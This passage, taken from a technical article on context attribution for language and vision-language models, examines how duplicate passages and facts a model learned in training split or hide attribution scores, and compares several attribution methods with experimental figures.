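| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 94% | 53% | 41% | 33% |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 25 | 76% | 20% | 56% | 11% |

For 41–56% of these answers, masking one location would wrongly suggest that the answer did not depend on the fact. In the text-only model, masking only the other copies also left 76% of answers correct, so in most cases neither the marked location nor the copies were necessary. Masking random lines covering the same area changed at most about 10% of answers, so the loss of text alone does not explain the effect.

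The samples are small, and the masks did not always remove the fact. InternVL3 and GPT-6.1 failed a check that Yuan and colleagues had set in advance, because too many control answers stayed correct. In many of those cases, the fact was still visible elsewhere, for example in a picture. Such answers stay correct under both kinds of masking, which makes the measured effect smaller.

Yuan and colleagues also ran ContextCite on the text-only model, with 128 random deletions of text blocks. When the fact had no copy, the marked block had an average score of 32.8. When it had copies, the marked block scored 10.1, but all the blocks containing the fact had a combined score of 30.6. The average rank of the best-placed marked block fell from 2.7 to 13.0. The scores split roughly as the either-passage example predicts for two or three copies, although they also depend on the length of the answer.

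In the same experiment, the scores of individual blocks had a rank correlation of only 0.46 between runs with 64 and 128 deletions. More deletions should reduce this noise, but the copies would still share the credit.

Splitting can affect decisions that depend on attribution. EVICT, a method for deciding when a model should withhold an answer, masks the region the model cites and withholds the answer if masking does not change it. If Qwen2.5-VL always cited the marked location, this test would reject 86% of its correct answers when a copy was present, compared with 16% in the controls.

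Masking every copy of a fact can show that an answer depends on the fact, but not which copy the model read. If A and B both contain the fact, a model that normally reads A can give the same results as one that reads B or a mixture, whether A, B or both are removed.

### When the second copy is in the model's weights

A language model may also have learned a fact during training. A passage containing that fact is then redundant with the model's memory, and deleting it may change nothing. If memory alone is enough for a correct answer, the output is 1 for every set of passages, so leave-one-out, the Shapley value and the surrogate all give every passage zero. The Shapley value splits credit between two redundant passages because the analyst can delete both, but an analyst who only edits the prompt cannot delete the memory. The surrogate includes the memory's contribution in its constant.

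In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) tested this by fine-tuning three language models on cybersecurity documents to add knowledge to their weights. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on multiple-choice questions, answered without any context, from 42% to 77% for LLaMA3-8B and from 54% to 97% for Qwen3-8B. They then gave each question six context segments, three from the training documents and three from documents not used in fine-tuning.

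They applied four attribution methods before and after fine-tuning:

- ContextCite
- AttriBoT, a faster approximation of leave-one-out
- TracLLM, which combines leave-one-out with the effect of adding a passage alone
- TokenShapley, which compares the model's internal representations of the response and the context

Scores from the first three methods fell after fine-tuning, while TokenShapley's changed only slightly. All four methods ranked the segments differently after fine-tuning. Agreement between each method's rankings before and after was between 0.34 and 0.56, on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives most weight to the top positions. Two random rankings of six segments would average about 0.32, so for some methods the two rankings agreed little more than they would by chance.

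Trinh and colleagues argue that a faithful method should give a segment the same score whether or not the model has also learned its content. That is reasonable if the score is meant to measure whether a segment supports the answer. But if it is meant to measure the effect of removing the segment, the score should fall, because the fine-tuned model depends less on the segment. The experiment also lacks a comparison with fine-tuning on unrelated documents, which would show how much the rankings change for other reasons.

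The researchers then used the scores to predict whether each segment came from the training documents. Accuracy was close to chance (50%), and the best method reached only 52%. A segment can score low because it is irrelevant or because the model already learned its contents in training, and deleting the segment does not show which.

*Cited but Unused* (2026) reports similar difficulty in determining whether a model's claims came from retrieved passages or from memory. It scores methods by the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Leave-one-out scored between 0.54 and 0.67 across six models, and ContextCite scored 0.51 on the one model it was tested on. Removing the whole context avoids the problem of duplicate passages and scored higher, at 0.62 to 0.75, but the model can still answer from memory.

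A passage can also influence an answer that the model could have given without it. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) trained classifiers on a model's internal activity to detect whether an answer came from the context or from memory. When either was sufficient on its own, the classifiers attributed 87% of answers to the context. But the accuracy of one type of classifier fell almost to chance when an unrelated passage contained the answer's exact words.

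Uniformly low scores therefore have at least three possible explanations: the passages are irrelevant, the model already knows the answer, or the passages duplicate each other. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, consider only the first two. Their method deletes one sentence at a time and measures how much the model's predicted words change, partly to avoid gradient saturation. They suggest marking an answer as having little evidence when every sentence scores below 0.02 bits. But scores could also be this low when the context contains two copies of a decisive sentence. Removing the whole context would help identify such duplication, because the answer should then change.

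### Grouping duplicates

Grouping, one of the remedies for collinear regressors, also works for duplicate passages if the analyst deletes the whole group at once. In the either-passage example, removing A and B together lowers the output by 1, the full value of the fact. Adding up individual scores works for collinear coefficients but can fail for duplicate passages. Leave-one-out gives A and B scores of 0 each, so their total is also 0. The surrogate's total is too low when there are three or more copies.

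The group version of RISE likewise measures the information that a whole group provides beyond the rest of the prompt, so two duplicates can have a positive joint score even though each scores zero individually.

The analyst first has to find the duplicates. Yuan and colleagues automated this by using a vision-language model to extract the fact from the marked location and then check whether other blocks of text established the same fact. Masking the blocks identified this way reduced the share of answers that stayed correct from 76–86% to 32–38% in three models. Masking every annotated copy reduced it to 20–24%. The automatic search found copies on only about half of the pages that had them, so a group of duplicates can still be incomplete.

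Masking every block that contained the same key words or numbers removed the answer at least as often as the automatic search did, but it covered three times the area. It also changed whether the answer was right for 9.5% of the control questions, compared with 3.3% for the automatic search. This method can mask unrelated blocks because a figure such as 41% can appear in many places with different meanings.

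Collecting more samples, a remedy for multicollinearity in regression, does not help here, because the analyst can already observe all four combinations of A and B in the either-passage example. Adding an interaction term for the product ab to the surrogate would make the fit exact. The term's coefficient is −1 when either passage is enough and +1 when both are needed, so it also distinguishes the two cases that have the same Shapley values. Testing every pair soon takes a lot of computation, since a context of 98 sentences has 4,753 pairs, and three copies of a fact would require testing triples as well.
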